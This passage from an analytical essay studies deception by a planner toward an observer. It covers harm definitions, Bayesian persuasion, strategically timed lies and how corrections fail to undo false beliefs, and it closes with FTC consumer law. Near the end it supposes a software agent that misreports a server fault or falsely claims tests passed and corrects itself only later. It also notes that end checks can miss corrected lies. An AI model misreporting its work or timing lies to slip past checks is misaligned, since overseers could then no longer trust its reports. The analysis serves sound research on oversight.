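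The 2023 definition handles delayed harm better than a sum of rewards does. Suppose both roads are open and worth 10 on the day, but the south road damages the car, and the repair will cost 6 next month. The planner says the south road is in good condition, and the observer takes it. Under the 2023 definition, the planner has deceived the observer as soon as the observer chooses that road, but a sum of rewards that stops at step 3 shows no loss. The designer could add expected later costs to the final payoff, although someone would have to estimate them.

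The last case is like that of Mary, the dying novelist who believes an insincere promise to publish her book. If she can do nothing in response, neither definition counts the promise as deception. But if she had known the promise was insincere, she might have asked another friend. In that case, the false belief would have caused her decision to stop looking.

### Deception without a loss

Mary's case supports a broader objection from the belief view, that people can be deceived without losing anything. Economists sometimes separate deception from loss too. In *Lying and Deception in Games*, Sobel (2020) defines deception without direct reference to consequences, calls a message's consequences "damage", and gives conditions under which deception must be damaging. A lie that the planner corrects before the observer chooses would then be deception without damage, and a definition based on loss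 would miss it.

One reply is to count accuracy among the observer's preferences. The slides *Deception and Damage* (2023) call one belief more damaging than another if acting on it gives the receiver a lower payoff in the true state, so the damage depends on the receiver's preferences. UC Irvine's *On the Relationship Between Damage and Deception* (2024) describes a talk in which Sobel matches each of several definitions of deception with a class of preferences for which behaviour is deceptive if and only if it causes harm. For example, an observer that values accuracy for its own sake is worse off whenever its belief error rises, so any lie it believes harms it.

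If the observer's reward includes its accuracy at every step, the timing problem returns, because a late correction can offset an earlier loss of accuracy even though it cannot reduce the loss from a wrong turn. The designer would again have to count only increases in error above the baseline.

Another reply is to keep the two tests separate and require the planner to pass both. The planner would fail the first if it knowingly gave the observer a false belief at any step, and the second if its choice left the observer worse off. A lie corrected before step 2 would fail only the first test, and covering the road sign would fail only the second, as long as the observer's loss was measured against what it would have received if the planner had done nothing.

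Separate tests are safer than a single score because a planner cannot make up for failing one by passing the other. They are also stricter, so the teacher's simplification would again need an exception. A designer who cares only about harm could reasonably use the loss test alone, but should then describe the result as protection from loss, not a guarantee of honesty.

### The trajectory that did not happen

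All these tests compare what the observer did with something that didn't happen. The comparison is easy in the two-road example, because we know the north road would have given the observer 10. It is much harder when one choice leads to others. If the observer had not been misled, it would have been somewhere else at the next step, with different options, and the planner might have told it different things. The comparison therefore requires a whole counterfactual trajectory, the course the episode would have taken if the planner had not misled the observer.

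The formula in the 2024 paper avoids most of this difficulty by evaluating every action in the same state, s, and holding the prior fixed. This works if earlier actions do not change what later ones can achieve, and if the observer would have learned nothing from any other source. The second condition fails if, for example, the observer would have read a road sign.

For training, a designer may only need to compare the observer's average reward over many simulated episodes with the usual planner and many with a silent one. But this comparison does not show what the planner did to a particular observer. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, illustrate the problem with a disease that kills half of those who go untreated. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, while another cures 80% and kills 20%. In both cases 80% of patients survive, but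 only the second treatment kills patients who would have lived without it (10% of the total). Identifying this difference requires a causal model of how the treatments work, in addition to the survival rates.

Richens and colleagues therefore measure harm and benefit separately, each compared with a default action. If the default on the two roads is silence, a lie does the observer 10 units of harm in the half of episodes where its coin would have sent it north, and none in the rest. Sharing the sensor reading does an average harm of 0.5, because one reading in ten is wrong and half of the observers who receive a wrong reading would otherwise have guessed correctly. Its average benefit is 4.5, which leaves the net gain of 4. The choice of default matters as much as the choice of baseline did for the loss. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) builds the default into the model as a level of utility,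 which a designer could set at 10 for an observer with a right to the truth.

Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, describe how to construct such trajectories in an MDP. At each step, one infers the chance factors from what happened, then changes the state or action and works out what those same factors would have produced. But an MDP gives only the probabilities of each outcome, and many causal models can share the same probabilities.

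Suppose that cars break down on one journey in five, whichever road they take, and that a breakdown on the north road reduces the payoff to zero. The planner sends an observer down the south road, where its car breaks down. If the car was faulty, it would have broken down on the north road too, and the observer lost nothing because of the lie. If the cause was a hazard on the south road, unrelated to conditions on the north road, the car would have had an 80% chance of getting through on the north road, and the expected loss is 8. If cars that break down on one road never do so on the other, the loss is 10. The breakdown rates are the same in all three cases, so from them we can conclude only that the loss was between 0 and 10.

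Lally and colleagues calculate bounds of this kind that also allow for errors in the estimated probabilities. Without further assumptions, the bounds are often too wide to be useful, and the uncertainty grows with each step. The researchers narrow the bounds partly by assuming that an outcome would have changed only if some other outcome had become relatively more likely. In the breakdown example, the chances are the same on both roads, so this assumption implies that the car would have broken down anyway and the lie did no harm. That is correct if the car was faulty, but not if a hazard on the south road caused the breakdown. An auditor who wants to hold the planner responsible would therefore need evidence about why the car broke down, as well as the planner's messages and the observer's route.

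Applying the 2023 definition requires establishing what the observer would have chosen at step 2 if it had known the truth, but not what would have happened to it afterwards. This makes the definition easier to apply to a single episode, provided that the observer's beliefs and the planner's intentions can be inferred from their behaviour. Ward and colleagues warn that this may not always be possible. A court or a designer cannot use the definition to work out how much the observer lost.

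## Observers who expect to be misled

The lie on the two roads works because the observer is naive. A planner cannot, on average, mislead an observer who knows its policy and updates by Bayes' rule, though the observer may still be wrong in particular episodes.

### What a known policy can do to beliefs

Let p be the probability the observer gives to the south road being open. The planner's policy sends message m with probability σ(m|S) if the south road is open and σ(m|N) if the north road is. The observer therefore expects to hear m with probability

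P(m) = p σ(m|S) + (1 − p) σ(m|N),

and its belief after hearing m is p σ(m|S) / P(m). Weighting each possible belief by the probability of the message that leads to it gives the expected next belief:

Σ P(m) × p σ(m|S) / P(m) = p Σ σ(m|S) = p.

The last step holds because the probabilities of all the messages add up to one. The expected next belief equals the current one under any policy, so the belief is a martingale. If the observer expected the next message to raise its belief, it should already have raised that belief.

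*Markovian Persuasion with Two States* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Hernández and colleagues, 2022) covers the case of a state that changes over time, where the expected next belief also includes the expected change in the state. Conversely, a planner can produce any spread of beliefs with the right average. Economists call such a spread "Bayes plausible".

Messages also cannot raise the expected belief error of an observer who knows the policy. If the south road is open with probability p, the error is 1 − p when it is open and p when it is blocked, so the expected error is 2p(1 − p). This function is concave, so spreading beliefs out around p can only lower the average error.

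For the two roads, suppose each road is equally likely to be open and the observer knows which of these rules the planner follows:

| Planner's known rule | Belief that the south road is open after "south" | Planner's average payoff | Observer's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says "south" whichever road is open | 0.5 | 3 | 5 |
| Names the blocked road | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Names the open road nine times in ten | 0.9 | 0.6 | 9 |

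An observer who knows that the planner always says "south" ignores the message and stays at 50:50. Always naming the blocked road is even worse for the planner, because the observer takes the other one. Under the third rule, the observer takes the blocked road in one episode out of ten and ends that episode with a belief error of 0.9, but its average error is only 0.18, down from 0.5.

Against this observer, the lie therefore earns the planner no more than silence, with or without an end check.

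The guarantee also depends on the observer knowing the planner's policy, and an observer often knows only how planners behave in general. Bayesian reasoning then protects the observer on average across the planners it might meet, but not against a particular dishonest one. Suppose four planners in five name the open road and the fifth names the blocked one. The observer correctly treats "south" as 80% reliable and receives 8 on average, but a dishonest planner still sends it down the blocked road every time.

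### Committing to a rule in advance

A planner can sometimes influence even an observer who knows its policy. In Bayesian persuasion, a planner announces a rule for releasing information and must then follow it. *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica, 2019) gives the example of Google reducing congestion by giving drivers noisy information about the state of the roads.

Suppose the planner collects a toll of 6 whenever the observer takes the south road, open or not, and the observer initially gives that road a 30% chance of being open. With no message, the observer goes north and the planner earns nothing. If the planner always told the truth, it would earn 1.8 on average. It earns more by announcing in advance that it will say "south" whenever the south road is open and in three-sevenths of the episodes when it is blocked. The observer then hears "south" 60% of the time,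 and each time it does, its probability that the road is open rises to 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. At that probability the two roads look equally good to the observer, and if it then goes south, the planner earns 3.6 on average.

Half the observers who go south find the road blocked. Yet the observer still receives 7 on average, the same as it would with no messages, and its average belief is still 0.3. The planner gains by making the observer just confident enough to go south.

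This works only if the planner cannot break its rule. Once it knows the south road is blocked, it has an incentive to say "south" every time, and an observer who expected that would learn nothing from the message.

### Advising someone who plans ahead

*Bayesian Persuasion in Sequential Decision-Making* (Gan, Majumdar and colleagues, 2021) extends persuasion to an MDP. The planner and the observer both see the current state, but only the planner sees another fact, such as the traffic, which affects the rewards and changes at every step. The planner commits to a rule for what to tell the observer, and the observer chooses the actions.

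If the observer considers only its immediate reward, the planner can work out separately for each state which actions its messages could lead the observer to take. It can then treat those possibilities as its own actions and solve an ordinary MDP. Gan and colleagues prove that this takes polynomial time.

A far-sighted observer also considers what it will learn later, so the information available in one state affects what it will do in another. The planner must then choose its messages for all states together. Finding even an approximately optimal rule is NP-hard, including when the hidden fact has only two possible values.

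Their small example shows why full disclosure can backfire. The planner wants the observer to pass through two states and finish in a third, but its information is useful only in the first. With full information, a short-sighted observer moves on as the planner hopes, and the planner earns 6, but a far-sighted observer keeps returning to the first state for more information, and the planner earns only 4/3. One remedy is to threaten to stop all messages if the observer ignores the advice. The threat lets the planner earn as much as it could from an observer who plans ahead but expects no further information.

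The hardness result applies to messages that depend only on the current state or on a fixed amount of memory. *Persuading Farsighted Receivers in MDPs* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2023) shows that a planner can sometimes do strictly better by using the whole history. If the observer gave up a good opportunity because the planner offered something better later, the planner has to deliver it, but the planner can be less generous if the observer gave up nothing.

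There are far too many histories to list, so Bernasconi and colleagues summarise each one in a single number, a promise. The promise is the least future reward that the observer can expect if it follows the advice. At each step, the planner uses the state, the hidden fact and the current promise to choose its advice, then sets a new promise for the next step. It keeps its promises if

expected reward now + expected next promise ≥ current promise.

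Like the remaining budget in Sauté RL, the promise is a single number added to the state in place of the history. When the planner keeps its promises, the observer can decide whether to follow the advice by comparing the promised reward with the reward it could get alone. The planner can therefore check each step separately, working backwards from the last.

The algorithm rounds promises to a grid and runs in time polynomial in the size of the problem and in 1/ε. The planner earns at least as much as it would under the best rule that the observer would always want to follow. The observer could gain at most ε by ignoring the advice.

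Bernasconi and colleagues call a planner "honest" if it keeps these promises, but the promises are about rewards. A planner that is honest in this sense could still recommend a blocked road in some episodes, as long as following its advice was worthwhile on average.

These results also assume that both sides know how likely each hidden fact is. *Sequential Information Design* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2022) studies a planner that has to learn those probabilities as it goes. No learning algorithm can then ensure, with high probability, that its advice is worth following in every round. The best available guarantee is a limit on how fast the observer's total loss from following the advice can grow. Early observers may therefore lose by trusting the planner before it has learned enough to advise them.

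### A true message that arrives late

A planner can also change what an observer does by delaying a true message. In *Beeps*, Ely (2016) considers a worker who stops to check for email once it is likely enough that some has arrived. The employer wants the worker to keep working and controls a beep that announces new email.

Suppose email arrives at random, once an hour on average, and the worker checks when the chance passes 50%. With no beep, the chance after t hours is 1 − e^(−t), which reaches 50% after about 42 minutes. Ely's formulas give these averages:

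| Employer's announced rule | Average time before the worker stops |
|---|---|
| No beep | 42 minutes |
| Beep as soon as email arrives | 60 minutes |
| Immediate beep for a random 80% of emails | 70 minutes |
| Beep 42 minutes after the first email arrives | 102 minutes |

Under the last rule, the worker hears nothing for the first 42 minutes, and its belief that an email has arrived rises to 50%. After that, silence means that no email had arrived as of 42 minutes ago. The chance that one has arrived since stays at 50%, which is just low enough for the worker to continue. When the beep sounds, an email has in fact arrived, and the worker knew about the delay from the start. But the worker has spent 42 minutes working that it would have spent on email if the beep had been immediate.

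Ely proves that a delay of this kind is the employer's best rule. Beeping immediately for 80% of emails, which is close to the best proportion, achieves much less because each beep sends the worker straight to the inbox.

The best delay varies with the situation. In Ball's *Dynamic Information Provision* (2023), the planner reports a changing state with a delay that shrinks over time and eventually vanishes. Even when the observer knows the current state, the planner can influence the observer by threatening to hide later changes. Chen and Liu (2026) find that whether the planner releases information gradually or all at once depends on its attitude to risk in the observer's stopping time. Silence can also prolong an opinion that is too favourable. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues describe a seller whose wine changes in quality with the climate. When buyers think the wine is better than its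 long-run average, the seller sometimes does best to say nothing, because their opinion then declines more slowly.

A planner that cannot commit has fewer options. Once an email arrives, Ely's employer would prefer to delay the beep further, so the worker has to trust that the employer won't change the setting. *Persuading the Principal to Wait* studies an adviser who influences when someone else acts. If the adviser can commit, it does best to reveal everything at once after a delay. Without commitment, an adviser who wants early action reveals everything immediately, and can end up worse off than if it had disclosed nothing. However, *Persuasion and Optimal Stopping* (2024) shows that a planner can move the goalposts a little at a time without commitment.

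A planner can gain less from observers who see past records sooner, even when those observers reason perfectly. *Markov Persuasion Processes with Endogenous Agent Beliefs* (Iyer, Xu and Zu, 2023) models a platform that advises a stream of users, each of whom sees the system's history after a lag. A longer lag lets the platform earn more under its best rule, though in some settings it makes no difference.

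### Truthful until it matters

Most observers are neither naive nor fully informed about the planner's policy, and they judge a planner by its record. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models someone who must decide whether to trust a person whose motives are uncertain. A person can become credible only by being reliable, so even one with opposed interests has a reason to give accurate and valuable information for a while. Eventually, that person may benefit more from using the reputation to "cash in". According to Bils, Judd and Smith's (2024) summary of this line of work, trust-building usually comes first, and exploitation then destroys the trust.

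In *The rational timing of surprise*, Axelrod (1979) considers when a government should use a double agent or a cracked code. Using either one risks revealing it, so the government may do better to save it for a more important event. Bils and colleagues study a spy who is a known adversary and leaves secret information unused for a while so that the target will think the spy is ignorant and act more openly.

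Observers in Sobel's model understand this incentive. *A Theory of Deception* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2010) assumes that observers understand it only partly. Their knowledge of how others behave is correct but coarse, and they adopt the simplest theory that fits it. An observer might know that dishonest advisers lie half the time, but not when they lie. The observer then takes a run of true messages as evidence of an honest character, when the adviser may only be waiting to lie. In psychology, the tendency to explain behaviour by character and overlook the situation is called the fundamental attribution error.

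*An experiment on deception, reputation and trust* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2020) reports a test of the theory in Paris with 417 participants, mostly students. A sender and a receiver played 20 periods together. In each period, the sender saw whether a new state was 0 or 1 and sent a true or false message about it. The receiver chose a number between 0 and 1, earned more the closer it was to the state, and then learned the truth. Human senders earned more the further the receiver's number was from the state. In the main version, one sender in five was a computer that always told the truth, and the fifth period counted five times as much as any other.

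Receivers knew the share of computers and knew that human senders lied about half the time overall, but not what those senders stood to gain. A receiver who assumed that human senders were equally likely to lie in every period would put the chance of a lie at 40% in the first period. After k − 1 true messages, it would put the chance of a lie in period k at

0.8 × (1/2)^k / (0.2 + 0.8 × (1/2)^(k−1)),

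which falls to 10% by period 5. But suppose a quarter of human senders always wait until then to lie, while the rest lie at random. The true chance is then 50%.

In 28% of cases, human senders told the truth for four periods and then lied in the fifth. The standard theory, in which everyone anticipates everyone else's strategy, predicted that this would happen 14% of the time and give senders no advantage. But senders who used this tactic averaged 361 points over the first five periods, compared with 292 for those who lied earlier. Among receivers who had seen no lie by period 5, 57% became more trusting or stayed equally trusting through that key period, while 24% became more trusting at first and then more cautious in period 5. The cautious group's expected earnings were 695 points, compared with 615 for the trusting group.

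Every false belief in this game ended as soon as the receiver had acted on it, so a check at the end of each period would have missed every lie. A limit on the number of lies would not have helped much either, because the experiment already fixed each human sender's total at 9, 10 or 11, and the senders gained by choosing when to lie.

The result held in some variations of the game. With half as many truthful computers, 25% of human senders used the tactic, although the standard theory predicted only 7.5%. When the fifth period counted ten times as much, the share fell to 19%, although the standard theory predicted a rise. But when the game stopped after the fifth period, only 5% used the tactic, and neither theory explains why. The coarse-reasoning theory fit the main results partly because Ettinger and Jehiel chose its share of sophisticated players, one quarter, to match the 28%. The theory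 also assumes, rather than explains, which situations people group together. *Analogy-Based Expectation Equilibrium and Related Concepts* (Jehiel, 2026) lists explaining this among the next steps for research.

Experience made receivers more careful. In the last two of five rounds, 30% of those who had already met the tactic were cautious at the key period, compared with 3% of those who hadn't. When receivers knew the senders' payoffs, 60% of those who had met the tactic were cautious, compared with 17% of those who hadn't, and the tactic stopped benefiting senders after the second round. Knowing the payoffs therefore helped, but mostly after receivers had seen the tactic used.

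### What a rule should assume

A designer rarely knows how sceptical an observer will be, so it is safer to assume a naive one when deciding which messages to forbid. If the designer wrongly assumes a sceptic, the rule may permit "south" on the grounds that nobody would believe it, and a naive observer who does believe it will receive nothing. If the observer turns out to be a sceptic instead, the rule forbids a message that would have had no effect, so the planner loses nothing by staying silent. Observers' experience can't reliably replace the rule, because inexperienced observers keep arriving.

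Sceptical observers also benefit from the rule. A sceptic who suspects the planner of making up a reading from its 90% reliable sensor will ignore the reading and receive 5 on average, but one who knows that an enforced rule prevents this can follow the reading and receive 9.

For corrections, by contrast, a cautious designer should not assume that the observer is naive and will accept a spoken retraction, because an observer who has caught the planner lying may not believe it.

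Researchers disagree more about delay. In *Lying and Deception in Games*, Sobel calls a message deceptive if it leads to beliefs further from the truth than another available message would. If silence counts as a message, any planner that withholds a conclusive record is deceptive, including Ely's employer. This definition seems too broad, because the worker knows exactly what the silence means and assigns the right probability to having email.

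The case changes if the employer says the beeps are immediate but secretly delays them by 42 minutes. The worker then takes silence as proof that no email has arrived. After the first 42 minutes, that belief is wrong half the time, even though every beep still correctly signals an email. The delay should count as deception, as silence does after a promise to warn someone, because the employer has given the worker a reason to rely on the silence.

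Delay alone should not count as deception, but it can still harm the observer. To prevent that harm, a designer needs a separate duty to inform, such as the limit of 0.1 on the belief error at each decision.

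## Whether a correction undoes a false belief

On the two roads, showing the record at step 3 reduces the belief error to zero, whatever the planner said earlier. An observer that follows Bayes' rule must respond to conclusive evidence this way, but people often don't. They may accept a correction, remember it, and still reason from the claim it corrected. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect.

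### The warehouse fire

The standard experiment comes from Johnson and Seifert's *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (1994). Their earlier conference paper, *Memory and Discredited Information* (1992), describes one version in detail. Sixty-four students read 13 short messages about an investigation into a warehouse fire, one to a page, without turning back. In message 5, two groups read that a closet on the premises had contained cans of oil paint and pressurised gas cylinders. One of these groups read a correction in message 6 saying that the closet had been empty. The other read the same correction in message 12. A third group read from the start that the closet was empty.

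The students then wrote down what they remembered, spent ten minutes on an unrelated task, and answered questions about the fire. Some questions were factual, while others required explanations, such as "What could have caused the explosions?"

| Average per student | Corrected in the next message | Corrected seven messages later | Never read the false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| References to the paint or gas as if they had been there | 3.5 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
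| Answers that fit careless storage | 4.0 | 3.5 | 1.3 |

All the students in the late group and 91% of those in the immediate group recalled the correction, and the pattern of results was the same without those who didn't. The two corrected groups did not differ significantly. A tight deadline for corrections would therefore have done little for these readers' later reasoning, although it could still protect someone who had to make a decision after reading the false information and before reading the correction.

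The correction removed a cause of the fire without supplying another. In another experiment, Johnson and Seifert found that students kept using a discredited claim if it helped explain the events, but not if the story mentioned the same materials only in passing. Giving readers a different cause can reduce their reliance on the discredited claim.

Researchers have two main explanations for why a false belief can persist after a correction, and they are compatible. People may store both the claim and its correction but retrieve only the claim when they need an answer, or they may never fully revise their picture of what happened. *The continued influence effect and situation models* (Hey, Schaper and Bayen, 2026) tested the second explanation with 435 people, who read a news report about the shutdown of a waterworks and gave their interpretations after the original claim and again after its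 retraction. The sources' credibility affected readers' final judgements, largely through the interpretation they held after the retraction. It had no effect if readers learned who the source was only after reading the statement. This is hard to explain by retrieval alone, because those readers also knew about the sources by the time they made their judgements.

### How much a correction achieves

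A close replication of the 1994 experiment found an effect less than half as large. Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023), in *I know It's false, but I keep thinking as if it were true*, gave a French translation of the fire story to 44 people online and asked them to divide points among possible explanations. Those who had read the false claim and its correction gave the paint and gas 21.7 points out of 60, while those who had never read the claim gave them 15.8. The difference (d) was 0.69 standard deviations, compared with 1.52 in 1994. With so few participants, the true figure could plausibly lie between 0.08 and 1.29.

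Laurent and colleagues also discuss two online experiments by Connor Desai and Reimers (2018), in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*. The comparison group read only the correction, which mentioned the paint and gas, and referred to these materials as often as readers who had first seen the false claim. The correction may have worked completely, or any mention of gas cylinders, even a denial, may make people think of them when explaining an explosion.

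On average, misinformation has only a small effect after it is corrected. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found a remaining effect of r = −0.05, which only just reached statistical significance. Here r is a correlation, and zero would mean that corrections removed the whole effect. Corrections have a much larger effect on belief, which *How to unring the bell* (Walter and Murphy, 2018) estimated at r = 0.35 in a meta-analysis of 65 tests.

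A correction can reduce a false claim's influence without eliminating it, and combining the reduction with the influence that remains has caused confusion. A 2023 meta-analysis by Chan and Albarracín concluded that attempts to debunk false claims about science were, on average, unsuccessful (d = 0.11). Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, objected that this average combined the two effects. Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, compares it to a dieter who wants to lose ten pounds and loses five. Counting the five pounds lost as +5 and the five still to lose as −5 gives an average of zero, even though the diet worked. When Simmons separated the two effects, corrections reduced belief by d = 0.48 and the false claims kept an influence of d = 0.39.

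In their reply to Butler and colleagues, Chan and Albarracin (2025) defend the combined measure as a test of whether corrections eliminate a misconception. They report the effect of corrections separately as d = 0.39 and write that they never suggested it was zero. An earlier meta-analysis covering more subjects found effects of 1.14 to 1.33. Simmons warns against relying on any of these averages because the studies differ so much. Both sides agree that corrections usually reduce belief in a misconception but often leave some of its influence.

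How much a false claim still influences people after a correction can depend on how persuasive it was at first. In *Continued influence of misinformation in times of COVID‐19*, corrections reduced the effects of negative and positive false messages about equally. Only the negative messages still had an influence afterwards, because they had initially changed attitudes more.

The benefit of a correction can also fade. Chae, Groeling and Song (2025), in *Time is the fire in which message effects burn*, followed nearly 7,000 people in two experiments. Fact-checks changed beliefs immediately, but most of the improvement disappeared within two weeks. The truth no longer came readily to mind, though participants hadn't necessarily forgotten it. Reminders to think about accuracy made the improvement last longer. An observer could therefore pass an end check on the day of the correction and be wrong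 again two weeks later.

### Beliefs that survive a debriefing

Research ethics generally requires psychologists who mislead volunteers to tell them the truth afterwards, which puts the psychologists in much the same position as the planner at step 3. *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception* (Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, 1975) studied whether this debriefing works. The participants were 60 high school students and 144 undergraduates, all female. Each tried an unfamiliar task and received a false result. According to Changing Minds' *Belief Perseverance*, the task was to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, and the false scores were 10, 17 or 24 out of 25.

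The experimenters then explained that they had fixed each result in advance and at random. Even so, participants who had "succeeded" continued to rate their own ability at the task higher than those who had "failed" did. In the second experiment, other students watched the session and overheard the debriefing, and their impressions of the participant's ability also persisted. One possible reason is that people look for explanations of a result. Someone who is told they did well may recall other evidence that they are perceptive, and that evidence still seems good after they learn the score was meaningless.

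Some participants received a fuller "process" debriefing, in which the experimenters also discussed how a first impression can outlast the evidence for it. Ross and colleagues found that this generally removed participants' mistaken beliefs about themselves. Greenspan and Loftus (2022) reviewed later work and similarly concluded that standard debriefings often leave some of the effect in place, and that explaining how the deception worked or having a longer, more personal conversation helps.

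The record on the two roads resembles the standard debriefing, because it establishes which road was open but gives the observer no reason to reconsider its other conclusions. A fuller correction would include the planner's admission that it said "south" to influence the observer's choice, and a warning to recheck any conclusions that depended on the message.

Evidence about impressions of other people is less consistent. In *Did he or didn't he?*, participants read 27 statements about a man named John, including in one case a claim that he had had an affair with his best friend's wife. Three experiments gave mixed evidence on whether such a claim still affected people's opinion of him after it was retracted.

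### Before, during or after a headline

*Timing matters when correcting fake news* (Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues, 2021) compared corrections given at three different times. In two experiments with 2,683 participants in total, people rated the accuracy of 18 true and 18 false headlines from social media. Some saw a "true" or "false" tag just before each headline, some alongside it, and some just after rating it. A control group saw no tags. A week later, everyone rated the same headlines again without tags.

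| When the tag appeared | Change in misclassified headlines a week later, compared with no tag |
|---|---|
| Before the headline | 6.6% more in one experiment, 5.7% fewer in the other |
| With the headline | 8.6% fewer |
| After the rating | 25.3% fewer |

Brashier and colleagues attribute this to feedback. A reader who has already judged a headline learns from the tag whether the judgement was right. People remember feedback well, especially when it surprises them. A reader who sees "false" first may pay little attention to the headline, and so fail to connect it with the tag. The results suggest that people remember both the headline and the correction, but forget the correction sooner. If false beliefs lasted because people refused to revise them, a tag shown in advance should have worked best, since there would have been nothing to revise.

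Much of the later tag's advantage came from true headlines. For false headlines alone, tags shown during and after reading did not differ significantly, and the later tag lowered the average rating by only 0.12 on a four-point scale. A similar experiment, *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted*, placed warnings before, during or after false headlines and found that they helped only briefly.

These results don't support letting a planner wait until step 3 to correct a false belief. The "late" tag came on the next screen, when readers had only rated the headline, whereas the observer would already have chosen a road by step 3.

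Advance warnings can still help if they are detailed. *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010) found that people relied less on retracted claims if they had first read a specific explanation of the continued influence effect. A designer could give an observer such an explanation at the start of an episode, though it would not fully protect them.

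### What one factual question would detect

A correction may fail to correct the false belief, undo the inferences the observer has already drawn from it, or restore the observer's trust in the source. Suppose the observer hears "south", decides that a recent storm must have hit the north side of the valley, and cancels a delivery there. After the planner shows the record, the observer answers an end check about which road was open.

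| What the correction may leave wrong | Example | Would the question detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| The belief | The observer still thinks the south road was open | Yes, if the belief is wrong when the check takes place |
| Inferences from the belief | The observer still thinks the storm hit the north side | No |
| Trust in the source | The observer ignores the planner's next honest reading | No |

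In the fire experiment, nearly all readers would probably have answered correctly if asked whether the closet was empty. Only their answers about the explosions and the fumes revealed that they were still using the false claim. An end check could include such questions, but the answers are harder to interpret. Students who had never read about the paint and gas still gave an average of 1.3 answers that fitted careless storage, so the designer cannot tell from one observer's answer that the planner caused the mistake. The designer would need to compare many misled observers with others who had not been misled.

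A check that measured inferences well could deter the lie. Suppose the rule limits the average error to 0.1 across several questions that depend on which road was open. The average error is 0.2 if the planner lies and then shows the record, but zero if it stays silent and then shows the record. The corrected lie, which would earn the planner 5, therefore fails the check. The planner's best permitted plan is to stay silent and show the record at the end, which earns it 2 on average and gives the observer 5 instead of nothing.

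Trust is harder to assess, because some loss of trust is reasonable after a lie. That loss can still do harm, since an observer that stops trusting the planner will also ignore its honest sensor readings.

An observer may also continue to trust earlier messages too much. In the experiment by Hey and colleagues, readers who learned about a source's credibility late did not adjust their judgements. Similarly, an observer who catches the planner in one lie may become wary of its future messages without reconsidering its past ones.

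There is less direct evidence on how correcting one's own falsehood affects others' trust. *Corrections of Scientific Misinformation are Impacted by Source Traits* measured trust in both the person who made a claim and the person who refuted it. The refuter's expertise and integrity increased both belief in the correction and trust in the refuter. But the planner both makes the false claim and refutes it. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections work better when they come from the source of the falsehood, which favours self-correction, although a source that lied on purpose may have less credibility than one that made a mistake.

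*Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?* compared plain corrections with ones that explained the false claim as an error or a lie. In the fire story, 65% of readers given a plain correction acknowledged it and still referred to the false claim at least once. The figure was 81% when the researchers presented the claim as an error and 50% when they presented it as a lie. In a story about a van crash, the corresponding figures were 22%, 25% and 18%. Admitting to a lie may therefore help an observer discard it, but the story made a bigger difference than the explanation.

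### From news stories to an agent at work

An observer on the two roads has some advantages over the readers in these experiments. The record identifies the open road, so it leaves no gap like the unexplained fire. If the observer drives up to a barrier, it can also see that the road is closed. And it probably has no prior loyalty to either road. Walter and Murphy found that corrections had a much larger effect on false claims invented for experiments (r = 0.48) than on real-world ones (r = 0.14), and a small effect in politics (r = 0.15). Claims about a road or a computer file seem closer to the invented kind, so correcting them may work better than fact-checking political news.

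Other reports are more like the warehouse fire. Suppose a software agent tells an engineer that a program is failing because of a faulty server, then retracts the claim without giving another cause. The engineer may accept the retraction and still plan the next repair as if the server were faulty. Long tasks also create conditions in which Walter and Tukachinsky found corrections less effective: the engineer may regard the agent as credible, the agent may repeat the claim in several progress reports, and hours may pass before the correction.

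If the false report concerns the engineer's own work, the debriefing experiments are a closer comparison. An engineer who is told that their design passed every test, and later learns that the tests never ran, may still think too highly of the design.

The readers in these experiments mostly had nothing to lose by being wrong, and they could not investigate for themselves. Someone supervising an agent has more reason to think carefully about a correction, but may also have made several decisions before receiving it. To measure the combined effect, researchers could have people supervise an agent that makes a false report and later corrects it, then compare the decisions they make after the correction with those of supervisors who never received the false report.

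## Corrected deception in consumer law and research ethics

A salesperson may get into someone's home by claiming to be conducting a survey, then admit that it is a sales call before asking for a signature. US consumer law can still treat the visit as deceptive, because the customer was misled when they opened the door. But if the customer sued over the purchase itself, a court applying misrepresentation law would usually find that the correction came in time, because the customer knew the truth when deciding whether to buy.

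### Deception at the first contact

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer law, defined a deceptive practice in a policy statement to Congress as one that is likely to mislead consumers, acting reasonably, about something likely to affect what they choose or do (FTC, 1983). The agency does not have to show that the practice deceived anyone, and the definition does not mention the seller's intentions. The agency can therefore judge an advertisement by its probable effect on the audience, much as a designer might judge a planner's policy before running it.

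Under the FTC's 1967 guides on bait advertising (16 CFR 238.2, *Initial offer*), a seller who secures the first contact or interview by deception violates the law even if the buyer later learns the true facts. In 1983 the FTC wrote more cautiously that such a seller "may" violate the law, giving as examples misleading "door openers", such as fake surveys, and offers to sell something the seller does not intend to sell. In both cases the buyer learns the truth before buying anything.

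A seller can still profit from a false belief after correcting it. The bait advertising guide describes a seller who attracts a buyer with a false impression of one product, discloses the facts, and switches the buyer to another product. The buyer has also lost time, which the correction cannot restore. In a case against the retailer Sears, the FTC similarly held that a money-back guarantee is no defence to deceptive advertising, because a refund does not cover the time and expense of returning a large item and finding a replacement. However, a seller that honours its guarantee may be less likely to face prosecution.

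A correction can prevent a violation if it is sure to reach people before they act. In one case the headline of a contest advertisement may have been misleading, but nobody could enter the contest without reading the text below, which removed the false impression. The agency accepted the text as a correction. It did not accept a fine-print disclaimer in a store's advertisements, because very few readers would have looked at it.

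### Disclosure before the purchase

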